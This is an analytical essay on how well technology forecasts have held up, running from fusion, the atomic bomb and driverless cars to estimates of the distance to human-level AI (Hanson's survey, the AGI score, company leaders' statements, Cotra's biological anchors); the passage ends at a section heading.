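| Level of effort | Demonstration plant |
|---|---|
| Level research budget | Perhaps never |
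| Moderate expansion | Early twenty-first century |
| Aggressive (the reference case) | 1998 |
| Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s |
| Maximum effective effort | Around 1990 |

The planners estimated the total cost at about $15 billion in 1978 dollars. *Prospects for practical fusion power* quotes a 1980 expert panel, which judged that fusion could be commercial before 2000 if the nation committed itself soon. That October, Carter (1980) announced in *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980* that he had signed a law making a working demonstration plant by 2000 a national goal.

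The commitment didn't last. *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* points out that the president signed the law just as the energy crisis was ending. By 1983 the energy department was telling Congress's audit office that it lacked the money to meet some of the law's requirements (GAO, 1983). Later in the 1990s, what Nuclear News (2002) calls a budget-cutting Congress ordered the closure of the American tokamak that holds the 1995 record.

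A forecast is hard to score when its condition was never met. The plan failed as a prediction of a plant by 1998, but it can also be read as a set of conditional forecasts, and its warning that a level budget might never produce a plant looks accurate. Still, the history doesn't show that enough money would have produced a plant by 1998. The planners themselves wrote that the date depended substantially on how optimistic one was about the physics.

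The goal was also less definite than a single triple-product figure suggests. In 2017 a laser experiment at the US National Ignition Facility reached a triple product of 1.6 × 10²², three times the power-plant level, but was far from being a power plant. Wurzel explains that lasers of this kind deliver to the fuel far less than 1% of the energy they consume. The facility first got more fusion energy out than its lasers delivered to the target in December 2022, with a ratio of 1.5, and Wurzel and Hsu report that the ratio reached 4.13 in 2025. They add that the triple product falls in the best laser shots because the burning fuel blows itself apart sooner. Beyond ignition, this usual measure of progress can therefore fall even as the technology improves.

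### Known science with money behind it

In 1941, people forecast the date of the atomic bomb by listing the work that remained and judging how long each part would take. They could not have extrapolated a date, since no bomb or chain reaction existed yet. Britain's MAUD Committee (1941), a group of scientists who had begun with "more skepticism than belief", concluded that a uranium bomb would work. The main remaining task was to separate the rare isotope uranium-235 from ordinary uranium. An industrial company estimated that the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943, provided no major unforeseen difficulty arose.

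A history from OSTI, the US energy department's office for scientific information, dates the committee's report to July 1941, so the committee was forecasting about two and a half years ahead. Enough uranium was ready in July 1945, four years after the report. The committee was right that a bomb could come during the war, but it underestimated the wait by more than a third. It also had a specialist's estimate that working out how to fire the two pieces of uranium together would take one or two months. Designers at Los Alamos spent about two years on the gun for doing this. The committee's cost estimate was even less accurate. It put the separation plant at about £5 million, or $20 million at the time, but the American plant that used the same method cost about $500 million.

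The American *Report of the Uranium Committee*, a letter Compton wrote in May 1941, was more cautious. It said that separating enough uranium would take three to five years on optimistic estimates, and that bombs could hardly be expected before 1945. The first test took place in July 1945. The committee also thought that, with enough support, physicists might achieve a chain reaction within 18 months, and they did so in 19, in December 1942. It considered heavy water the most promising material for slowing the neutrons down and graphite less hopeful, but graphite worked first. Since either material would do, this mistake hardly affected the date.

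Another forecast in the same letter shows how much funding matters. Compton called power for ships perhaps the most straightforward use of atomic energy, and judged that it could hardly become important within three years of the first chain reaction. The American submarine Nautilus first sailed under nuclear power in January 1955, twelve years after the reaction. Compton was not wrong, because he had given three years as a minimum, but the submarine took four times that long. The bomb, which had a vast wartime programme behind it, arrived in the first year he thought possible.

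The Apollo era produced one forecast that came true and one that did not. In May 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade, and Apollo 11 landed in July 1969. When he spoke, the United States had put one man into space, for fifteen minutes, and NASA had not yet chosen how to land on the Moon. But the physics was well understood, and NASA's spending rose to more than 4% of the federal budget in 1966. Weeks after the landing, the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun proposed landing people on Mars in 1982. He knew far more about space travel than anyone had in 1961, but the government never funded the plan.

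Kennedy's date was partly a decision, because Congress and NASA chose a budget and accepted risks to meet it. Such dates are more reliable with a sustained commitment but nearly worthless without it. A forecaster in 1961 needed to judge the government's persistence at least as carefully as the engineering.

### Work that looks nearly finished

Engineers can misjudge how much work remains even when the science is known, money is ample and the goal is fixed. Ford and Sterman (2003), in *Overcoming the 90% Syndrome*, describe projects that reach about 90% completion on schedule, then stall and take roughly twice the planned time. A senior manager at one company told them that its products took 225% of the projected time on average, with a standard deviation of 85%.

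Their explanation is that teams discover late how much work they have to redo. In their model of a project, staff complete a task and pass the work to quality checkers, who miss some of the errors. The next team builds on the faulty work. When a later test reveals an error, the original team has to correct it, and every team that relied on the faulty work has to redo its own part. Until then, managers count all of this work as finished.

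Ford and Sterman describe two chip design projects, code-named Rattlesnake and Python. The table compares the actual wait after each deadline with the wait calculated from the share formula, which assumes that work counted as complete really is complete.

| Project | Planned length | Share complete at the deadline | Further wait by the share formula | Actual further wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rattlesnake | 34 weeks | 79% | 9 weeks | 47 weeks |
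| Python | 39 weeks | 73% | 14 weeks | 30 weeks |

On Rattlesnake, tests of the first prototype revealed major problems, so the team went back to the design. Tests of the second prototype revealed more. On Python, progress slowed from 1.8% a week to 0.9% after the deadline. These percentages came from counts such as finished lines of code, so wishful thinking doesn't fully explain the problem. Two projects can't show how common the syndrome is, but Ford and Sterman cite earlier work that found it in software, construction and consumer electronics.

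In the model's standard case, teams carry out 55% more tasks than the project nominally contains. A team that has done 90% of the tasks once and redone none of them has therefore put in only about 58% of the eventual effort. The syndrome appears in the model even when staff and money are ample, because each round of testing and correction still takes time. Increasing the overlap between stages by half cut the project's duration by 22% but raised the errors left in the product at the end from 5% of the project's scope to 6.7%.

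Incentives make the delays worse. Managers in the Python project's organisation often had to plan around targets that assumed little or no rework, even when they knew from experience to expect more. *The Liar's Club* (2003), a companion paper, uses the same kind of model to show that delays grow when staff hide known rework from managers and colleagues. Outsiders therefore have reason to discount insiders' reports that a project is nearly done, even when they come from the people who know it best.

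Driverless cars pose a related problem for forecasters, because nobody has identified all the work that remains. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, said his team was determined that his eleven-year-old son would not need a driving licence in four and a half years. In June 2016 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, said he considered autonomous driving basically solved and that complete autonomy was probably less than two years away. Both dates passed with almost no driverless cars open to the public.

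Second Thoughts argues that such problems come to light only gradually. A self-driving car has to stay in its lane before its makers can learn about windblown rubbish, and it has to cope with rubbish before it covers enough miles to meet many fire crews. The essay's author knew of nobody who had expected protesters to disable cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. One car drove into wet concrete. Because the work uncovers new problems, an honest estimate of the share solved can fall even as a team makes progress. If a team has solved 80 of 100 known problems, then solves ten more and discovers another fifty, its share falls from 80% to 60%.

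The argument explains why early estimates are too optimistic, but it offers no way to tell when the list will stop growing. The essay said in 2023 that driverless cars were still not ready for general use, sixteen years after a promising 2007 race organised by the US military's research agency. By April 2025 Waymo, the successor to Google's project, was selling more than 250,000 driverless rides a week in a few American cities. Cruise, the other company the essay named as a leader, had left the business after its owner, General Motors, stopped funding it. Whether driverless cars had arrived by then depends on what counts as arrival. Waymo's customers could ride without a driver, but nobody could buy a car that would drive itself on any road, which is closer to what Musk seemed to promise.

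An unclear finish line also explains much of Geoffrey Hinton's error about radiologists. Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. According to the New Republic, he found it completely obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, although he allowed that it might take ten. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported fast-growing demand for radiologists and average pay of $571,000 in 2025. The young doctor who wrote the New Republic article knew people who had chosen other careers because of predictions like Hinton's, and described what was by then the largest shortage of radiologists in history.

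In Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), Hinton gives two reasons why his prediction was wrong. First, when AI makes scans quicker and cheaper to interpret, hospitals do more of them, so the number of radiologists need not fall. Second, he knew too little about the job. He based his idea of it on a former student who didn't much like people and had found a post in which he only interpreted scans. Most radiologists also do other work, such as discussing treatment.

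Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, and says he was "way early". In May 2025 he told the New York Times that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He may be right, but without a new date his forecast would be hard to disprove. It also covers only part of his original advice. Whether to stop training radiologists depends on how many of them hospitals will need, and in 2026 Hinton said he didn't know whether there would be more or fewer.

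Hinton knew as much as anyone about the technology, but his forecast covered more than the technology itself. A forecast that AI would match radiologists on particular kinds of scan would have had a much clearer endpoint and would probably have been more accurate.

### Conditions that separate the cases

The table rates each case on four conditions. The ratings are rough and depend on hindsight.

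| Case | Forecast | Outcome | Known science | Measured trend | Clear finish line | Sustained funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genome | Planners: 2005 | 2003 | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Chess | Russell and Norvig, 1995: 1997 | 1997 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Go | Coulom and Bostrom, 2014: about 2024 | 2016 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft speed | Trend to 1965: orbital speed around 2000 | Record unchanged since 1976 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
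| Fusion | US plan, 1976: demonstration plant in 1998 | None yet | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| Atomic bomb | MAUD Committee: end of 1943; Compton: 1945 at the earliest | 1945 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Apollo | Kennedy, 1961: by the end of the decade | 1969 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Driverless cars | Musk, 2016: less than two years | Paid rides in a few cities by 2025 | Partly | Partly | No | Mostly |
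| Radiology | Hinton, 2016: five years, perhaps ten | Radiologists in short supply | Partly | No | No | Yes |

Whether a technology had a measured trend distinguishes the successes from the failures less well than one might expect. Aircraft speed and fusion had excellent records to extrapolate, while the atomic bomb and Apollo had none worth using. The trend helped most in chess, where progress did not depend on continued government funding because manufacturers were already improving the necessary computing hardware for other customers.

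The conditions mainly protect against predicting dates that are too early. Go met most of them, but its forecasters were still wrong because a new method arrived that the specialists had not expected and the trend did not reflect. This can happen even when a field has ample funding and a clear goal.

Known science is also much easier to recognise afterwards. The MAUD Committee wrote in 1941 that the principle of its separation method was certain and that applying it did not look unduly difficult. Carter said in 1980 that there was considerable confidence that researchers could achieve a controlled fusion reaction. The first programme was four years from success and the second was still decades away, but a reader at the time would have had trouble telling this from the wording.

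## Estimates of how much of the way to human-level AI has been covered

In the 2010s, AI researchers with long experience typically judged that their fields had come 5 to 10% of the way to human-level abilities over the previous twenty years. In August 2026, the head of research at OpenAI estimated that the company was about 80% of the way to AGI. We can now check the early estimates against what AI systems can do. It is too soon to check the recent ones, but we can examine what they measure and what dates they imply.

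### Hanson's survey

At a 2012 conference on probability-based AI, Hanson, an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, guessed that the field's progress over the previous twenty years was 5 to 10% of the distance it still had to go to reach human-level abilities. His guess applied mainly to the areas he knew best, and he had noticed no acceleration. A few other attendees who had been in the field for twenty years roughly agreed.

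Over the next five years, Hanson put the question to about a dozen more researchers, often after a talk or at a workshop, and most answered for their own subfield. He asked them to judge the subfield as people had conceived of it twenty years earlier, so that they couldn't redefine it around whatever had gone well. The most common answer listed in AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) is 5%. Thore Husfeldt gave the lowest, less than 0.5% for explanations that people can understand. Boi Faltings said that machines had passed people twenty years earlier at constraint satisfaction, which means finding values that meet a set of conditions, as in drawing up a timetable. Four respondents saw progress speeding up, three saw no change and two saw it slowing.

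Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away at current rates, and perhaps a great many centuries. AI Impacts calculated a median of 372 years, which equals the 380 years implied by an answer of 5% in 2012 minus the eight years that had passed by 2020. Husfeldt's answer implies a wait of nearly 4,000 years, and Faltings's implies no wait.

AI Impacts got one date from such different answers by assuming that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. This assumption could be wrong if people call a system human-level when only a few subfields have reached that level, or if some necessary subfields don't exist yet. If human-level AI must do nearly all cognitive tasks and each subfield advances separately, the slowest subfields determine the date, so the median gives a date that is too early.

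### Why experience changes the answer

The 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI asked machine learning researchers a more precise version of the question. Respondents considered three levels of progress in their area: where it was when they started, where it was now, and where it would need to be for software to have roughly human-level abilities at the tasks the area studies. They then estimated how much of the distance from the first level to the third had been covered, as a fraction. AI Impacts used 107 of the 111 responses, leaving out people who said their area had already reached the third level.

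| Respondents | Number | Median wait from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's sample | about 15 | 372 years |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the area | 8 | 142 years |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years in the area | 38 | 86 years |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 years |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years in the area | 69 | 24 years |

Hanson suggested that his figure was much longer because he asked only people with at least twenty years in their field. The 2016 answers partly support this explanation, though the comparison is based on eight people. The surveys also covered different fields. Hanson's included analogical reasoning and knowledge representation, which nobody in the 2016 survey named as their area.

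Arithmetic may explain part of the gap between veterans and newcomers. Suppose human level is 100 on some scale, and a field has reached 10 by doubling its level every five years. A researcher who started 20 years ago saw it rise from 0.6 to 10, about 9% of the way, and the share formula gives another 192 years. A researcher who started five years ago saw it rise from 5 to 10, about 5% of the way, and the formula gives 90 years. Both judged the distance correctly, but the field will reach human level in about 17 years if the doubling continues.

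The more progress has accelerated, the closer the implied waits come to being proportional to respondents' years in the field. If nearly all the progress came in the last few years, the answer of someone with 24 years in the field would imply a wait six times as long as that of someone with four. That is about the gap between the most and least experienced groups in the survey. 67% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area. AI Impacts notes that its estimates are probably too long if the acceleration continues.

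Hanson gave a different explanation in AI Impacts' 2019 interview. He said that people who have worked in AI for a long time can best judge how far away human-level AI is because they have seen many more kinds of problem. They can look at an impressive system such as AlphaGo and list the simplifying assumptions that made its task easier. He said newcomers are more likely to think that a machine that can match people at one hard task can soon match them at everything, as people thought about chess in the 1960s.

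Both explanations could be right. Veterans may judge the distance better than newcomers and still get a less accurate date, because the formula averages their field's recent progress with its slow early years. Some of the survey answers also seem to have been rough guesses. Answers for machine learning as a whole implied a wait of 32 years, while those for narrower areas implied 44, although the whole field should take at least as long as its typical part.

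### The old answers against what AI can do now

We can test the assumption of a steady pace before human-level AI arrives. A field that covered 5% of the distance in the twenty years to 2012 should have covered another 3.5% by 2026. The table shows this calculation for several of Hanson's subfields, with each share counted from twenty years before the expert's answer.

| Subfield | Answer, with its year | Share by 2026 at the same pace | State in 2026 |
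|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | 5% (2012) | 8.5% | Above most people on some tests |
| Natural language | 20% (2013), 10% (2016) | 33%, 15% | Human level on many tests |
| Analysis of large data sets | 5% (2015) | 8% | AI agents do some specialists' work |
| Robotic grasping | under 1% (2014) | under 2% | Advancing, but hard to measure |
| Robotics | 5% (2016) | 7.5% | Advancing quickly, still behind |

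Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reviewed the oldest answers in 2023 and thought the method was making terrible predictions. Melanie Mitchell, whose own work used puzzles about strings of letters, had given the 5% estimate for analogical reasoning. Christiano tried ten such puzzles on an OpenAI model, which got nine right. By 2025, according to Khoja and Hiscott, the best models also beat most people on Raven's matrices, a visual reasoning test, when given the pictures described in words, but they scored 15 to 40 points lower when given the pictures themselves.

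AI has exceeded the old forecasts most in language. In 2025, GPT-5 earned full marks for reading and writing on the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an essay (updated October 2026) from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, cites a New York Times test in which most people preferred AI writing to passages by famous novelists. Estimates of 15% or even 33% of the way to human level seem too low for language.

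The evidence for data analysis is more anecdotal. The same essay quotes Ken Griffin, who runs one of the largest hedge funds. In January 2026 he complained that AI reports turned to garbage after the first few sentences, but in May he said agents were doing in hours or days what people with finance PhDs used to do in weeks or months.

Computer vision has improved a great deal but unevenly. The demonstration that most impressed Hanson in 2012 was of a system that wrote sentences about short videos. Judges found 27% of the sentences true and 8% relevant to what mattered in the video. By 2025, a single written prompt was enough to generate a video of otters on an aeroplane. Yet the best models that year were barely better than chance at judging whether the events in a video were physically possible. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 finished a Pokémon game in 50 hours using only the screen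 images, which is around the human level.

The low answers for robotics look less wrong. 80,000 Hours describes robotics as advancing rapidly but behind other kinds of AI. Christiano found Aaron Dollar's figure of less than 1% for robotic grasping hard to evaluate, though he doubted that the following decade had added less than 10%. Other answers are even harder to check. There is no obvious measure of progress in knowledge representation, and Timothy Meese's 5% for early human vision may refer to how well scientists understand the eye and brain.

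These comparisons are stronger evidence against the assumed pace than against the original shares. AI may have been 5% of the way to human-level AI in 2012. If that share had doubled every three and a half years, it would have reached 80% in 2026. Xu and Shulman's argument that growing computation should speed up progress therefore did better than Hanson's linear extrapolation, at least in the fields that depend on software alone.

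Repeating the question would show how researchers' judgements have changed, and Christiano expected much higher percentages. But later surveys seem to have asked mainly about dates. *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* (2022) reports that researchers surveyed in late 2019 gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. We can't tell from a date alone whether a respondent has changed their mind about how much progress remains or how fast it is happening.

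### Reading the AGI score as a distance

The AGI score of Hendrycks and colleagues replaces one person's overall impression with many smaller judgements. Each of its ten abilities is divided into narrower skills, which are scored separately. Long-term memory storage, for example, has four points for linking new pieces of information, three for remembering the gist of stories and events, and three for exact recall. The definition specifies tasks and gives examples, and people grade the systems by hand.

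| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Points still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 4 |
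| Speed | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Total | 27 | 57 | 43 |

Extending the trend in the total score gives a full score of 100 after another 3.4 years. But 23 of the 43 missing points are in three abilities that did not improve at all, so extending each ability's trend separately would never reach 100. Also, ten of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained came from vision and hearing, where the tested version of GPT-4 scored zero because it couldn't process images or sound. Developers can't repeat the large gain from adding those senses.

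Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia that severely limited its usefulness. They add that developers can use a model's strengths to hide its weaknesses. A model that can hold a set of documents in its working memory appears to remember them, but this takes a lot of computation and stops working for jobs that need weeks of accumulated experience. Similarly, a search tool can compensate for a model's tendency to make things up.

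Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights for the same reason. The score also leaves out the ability to act independently. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, the definition doesn't make clear whether a system qualifies if it does tasks only when prompted. A forecaster interested in AI that can run a project alone therefore needs a different endpoint.

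A score of 100 may be too demanding a standard for human-level AI in one respect, because it requires mastery of every tested skill. Hendrycks and colleagues say that this is more than one would expect of everyone with a degree, so many educated adults would presumably fall short.

Newer scores would help show whether the missing abilities are improving, but in August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, a paper from November 2026, also relied on the original table. The 57% score is therefore for a model from August 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then.

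### Nine components out of ten

A more informal argument that human-level AI is close uses an analogy. Suppose a technology needs ten components, and engineers have worked out how to build nine of them, one after another, over 45 years. It would be odd to say that the technology is still far away because nobody has made any progress on the tenth. At that average pace, the tenth would take five more years.

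This argument depends on the last component being about as hard as the others. If people solve the easiest problems first, the last one will be harder, and it may turn out to consist of many components itself. But earlier work can also make it easier. For example, someone designing a thinking machine from scratch might need a full theory of how reasoning works, while someone improving a language model might need only a change to its training.

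Some people who make this argument think the missing component is fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. They also say that current models just seem close to human level. But if the models lack the most important component, that impression may be a poor guide to how much progress remains.

Khoja and Hiscott's analysis of GPT-5 comes close to the nine-out-of-ten picture, since they think only long-term memory storage needs a breakthrough. Their evidence that the other abilities don't need one varies in strength. On a test of spatial reasoning, OpenAI's models improved from 44% in May 2024 to 71% in August 2025, against a human average of 89%. At that pace they would reach the average in another ten months. The evidence is much weaker for understanding how physical objects behave, where the best models hardly beat guessing. Khoja and Hiscott classify this as an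 ordinary engineering problem largely because general progress tends to improve many abilities at once.

The opposing list of six unsolved problems, from hierarchical planning to reliability, implies that human-level AI is much further away. Its strongest item may be data efficiency. DeepMind's AlphaStar learned the video game StarCraft II from 971,000 human games, equivalent to about 18 years of continuous play, and then practised against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. People become experts with a tiny fraction of that. Hierarchical planning is difficult because tasks contain other tasks. For example, making a sandwich includes fetching bread, which includes walking to the kitchen.

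Reliability matters more as tasks get longer. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step task only 12% of the time, but at 99% per step it completes the task 82% of the time. In 2023, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, compared language models to his Tesla, which appeared to do everything but was still far from reliable.

The claim that language models had made no progress on any of the six problems no longer holds for generalisation, the ability to cope with situations unlike those in training. The ARC-AGI-3 test puts a system into an unfamiliar game without instructions. *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* (Harvey, 2026) reported that when the test launched in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1% and people scored 100%. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard rules. It scored 99.9% when it could keep its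 reasoning from one move to the next, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

The same model got both scores, so much of its remaining difficulty on this test came from a lack of memory within a game. Storing its reasoning solved that problem, but this isn't the same as learning from months of experience. Continual learning, which is on both lists, still looks like the clearest gap.

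### What company leaders have said

The heads of the leading AI companies have all said that AGI is near, but they rely on different kinds of evidence. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has appealed most directly to a trend. 80,000 Hours quotes him as saying in January 2026 that if the exponential continued, it could not possibly be more than a few years before AI was better than people at essentially everything. In that forecast he did not specify what measure is growing or what level it must reach. A year earlier he had said he was more confident than ever that powerful capabilities were two to three years away.

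Altman has used both methods. In January 2025 he said that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, a judgement that no essential discovery was missing. In July 2026 he said that humanity was already in the singularity, a period of runaway technological change. According to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*, he described progress as an exponential curve with no single defining moment. If he is right, extrapolating the curve can't give a date of arrival.

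The most definite estimates came from interviews with TIME the following month. Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026) reports that Altman expected OpenAI to have a system he would consider AGI by the end of the year, and that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, estimated the company was about 80% of the way there. Infobae notes that Chen's figure is an internal estimate, since there is no scale for measuring progress toward AGI.

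Chen doesn't make clear where he starts counting, and the implied wait depends on the starting point. At a constant pace, the last 20% takes a quarter as long as the first 80%. If the count starts with OpenAI's beginnings about ten years earlier, another two and a half years remain. Altman's deadline was four months away, which fits a constant pace only if the count began 16 months before, in spring 2025. The two statements could still agree if progress had become much faster.

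Eight days after the interviews appeared, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI. OpenAI is unlikely to have covered the last 20% in eight days, so Brockman and Chen probably had different endpoints in mind. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Altman had just called AGI a poorly defined term and, at best, "an irrelevant marketing term".

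Under the definition in OpenAI's charter, AGI has to act with a high degree of autonomy and do most economically valuable work better than people can. Astra had strong but incomplete results on tests of such work, scoring 73% at operating a computer, 59% on realistic office tasks and 41% at automating multi-step workflows. OpenAI did not formally claim in its launch materials that the model was AGI.

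Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has been the most specific about what is missing. In January 2026 he said that AGI would probably need one or two more big breakthroughs, and suggested continual learning, better memory, more efficient use of context, and better long-term reasoning and planning (Kantrowitz, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, 2026). This list has changed much less than his predicted dates for AGI. In February he gave a similar one that added consistency (Observer, *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs*, 2026).

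| When he spoke | His estimate | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 3 to 5 years | 2028 to 2030 |
| December 2025 | 5 to 10 years | 2030 to 2035 |
| February 2026 | 5 to 8 years | 2031 to 2034 |
| May 2026 | around 2030, possibly sooner | 2030 or earlier |
| October 2026 | 2 to 3 years | 2028 or 2029 |

The last estimate comes from Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, which links his growing confidence to progress with autonomous agents. It also lists the problems he had named in an interview that April: continual learning, memory, reasoning and consistency. Between February and October, he seems to have shortened his estimate of how long much the same problems would take to solve. That may have been reasonable, because faster progress elsewhere is some evidence about how quickly researchers will solve the remaining problems, but his list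 itself contributed little to the change of date.

Company leaders see unreleased models and know their researchers' plans, so their judgements deserve some weight. But they also gain when investors and recruits believe success is near. Hassabis has acknowledged using some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously.

### Reasons to think the distance is still long

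Hanson has reasons besides his survey to expect a long wait. He argued in 2019 that innovation consists mostly of many small advances, and that even a large insight usually needs many smaller ones before it becomes useful. On this view, if AI has taken seventy years to get at most halfway to human level, it is very unlikely to cover the rest in five. He had also seen earlier booms in which people pointed to demonstrations that were just as impressive for their time.

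Hanson also thought that intelligence consists of many tools, each useful for a limited range of problems. On this view, researchers have to build each ability more or less separately, so it makes sense to ask about subfields one at a time. But much of the progress since then has come from general models that improve at many things together. For instance, OpenAI's first reasoning model became better at legal reasoning, although its developers do not seem to have trained it for that. I think this is the main reason the answers from separate subfields predicted the pace of progress so poorly, though robotics still fits Hanson's view fairly well.

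The best current argument for a longer wait is that AI will become superhuman at well-defined tasks such as mathematics and coding, but that other work is harder to train it for. 80,000 Hours, which itself puts the chance of AGI by 2035 above 50%, attributes this difficulty to how developers train models. They reward correct answers, which works best when a computer can check the answer quickly. A project that lasts for months, has unclear goals and depends on knowing the organisation gives much less to check. If most professional work is like this, rapid progress on tests is weak evidence of how much of the work remains.

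If coding takes up half of a software engineer's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the engineer's overall output less than doubles, because the other half of the work takes as long as before. AI could still be improving quickly at the messier tasks, and 80,000 Hours cites evidence that it is, but it starts from a lower level.

Individual sceptics have had a mixed record. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said that no model trained on text would ever learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within months, OpenAI's models could correctly say what happens to the object. By 2025 LeCun expected AGI in several years. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away and dismissed the AI agents of the time. Two months later he tried newer coding agents and said he had never felt so far behind as a programmer.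 His surprise shows how quickly programming changed, but it doesn't refute his forecast, which has nine years left to run.

### The receding finish line

Solving a task sometimes shows that it was a smaller part of intelligence than people had thought, as happened with chess, so more progress remains than it had seemed. The opposite can also happen. LeCun's question about the table seemed to require physical experience, but text turned out to be enough.

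A forecaster can allow for new problems by subtracting the rate at which they appear from the rate at which researchers solve the old ones:

wait = known problems left ÷ (problems solved per year − new problems found per year)

If 40 problems remain and researchers solve ten a year, they seem to be four years from finishing. If the work also uncovers eight new problems a year, they are 20 years away, and if it uncovers ten, the number remaining never falls. People rarely record when they added a problem to their list, so nobody has a reliable figure for how fast new problems appear.

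Tests show the same pattern. Epoch AI designed the hardest level of its FrontierMath benchmark to remain too hard for AI, but GPT-6 Astra had essentially solved it just over a year after its release. Epoch then moved on to 50 unsolved research problems, and in September 2026 it listed six of them as solved by AI. When Astra nearly completed ARC-AGI-3, the organisation behind the test said this did not prove Astra was AGI, because the test's games are closed and follow fixed rules, unlike the real world.

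Critics sometimes call replacing a test after a machine passes it "moving the goalposts", and it can be. If someone says that passing a test would show human-level AI has arrived, then rejects the test once a machine passes, nobody can check their forecast. But a new test may also identify a real weakness that the old one missed. Observers can distinguish these cases more easily if the test's designers say in advance what a high score would and would not show.

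Hendrycks and colleagues avoid part of the problem by taking their ten abilities from a theory of human intelligence that psychologists developed before the current arguments about AI. This means nobody can quietly drop memory from the list because models are bad at it, or add an ability because models have become good at the original ten. But a system could score 100 and be unable to manage a long project without supervision, and many people would then say that human-level AI had not arrived.

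## Models that join a computing trend to an estimated finish line

Forecasters can also express the distance to human-level AI as the amount of computation needed to reach it, as Moravec did in 1988. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), in 1999 he moved his predicted date from 2010 to 2040, and around 2000 Kurzweil and future DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg used similar reasoning to predict AGI in the late 2020s.

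### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020, as Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* recounts, Open Philanthropy asked its researcher Ajeya Cotra to report on when human-level AI would arrive. Her draft defines its target, transformative AI, as AI that could raise world economic growth from 2–3% a year to 20–30%. The calculation combines three extrapolated trends:

effective compute = (spending on a training run ÷ price of computation) × algorithmic gain

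The part in brackets is the number of operations a developer can buy. The algorithmic gain expresses better methods as extra computation, so it doubles if a new method reaches the same performance with half as many operations. Transformative AI becomes possible when effective compute reaches the finish line, the number of operations it would take to train it with 2020 methods.

Cotra had no AI data showing how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, so she based several estimates, or anchors, on biology. The largest counts the computation in the nervous systems of all animals throughout evolution, most of which took place in nematode worms. Others start from the human brain and depend on how far ahead an AI must learn to plan. A system that only has to do what a brain does in a few seconds needs much less training than one that must carry out plans lasting years. According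 to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, Cotra divided 90% of her probability among the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them are much too low.

The result is a probability for each year, with a median near 2050. A rough calculation gives about the same date. Alexander puts the remaining distance from GPT-3, in 2020, at about twelve factors of ten in effective compute. If effective compute grows 2.5-fold a year, each factor of ten takes about two and a half years, so all twelve would take about thirty years, until 2050.

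In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, added a feedback loop in which AI automates research tasks, algorithms and chips improve faster as a result, and the next stage of automation comes sooner. His central estimates were that AI needs 100 times more effective compute to go from automating 1% of tasks to 20%, and another 10,000 times more to reach 100%. Open Philanthropy notes that the framework assumes AGI will come from improving and scaling up current methods, without a new paradigm. By Alexander's figures, the feedback loop moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043.

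### Checking the growth rates

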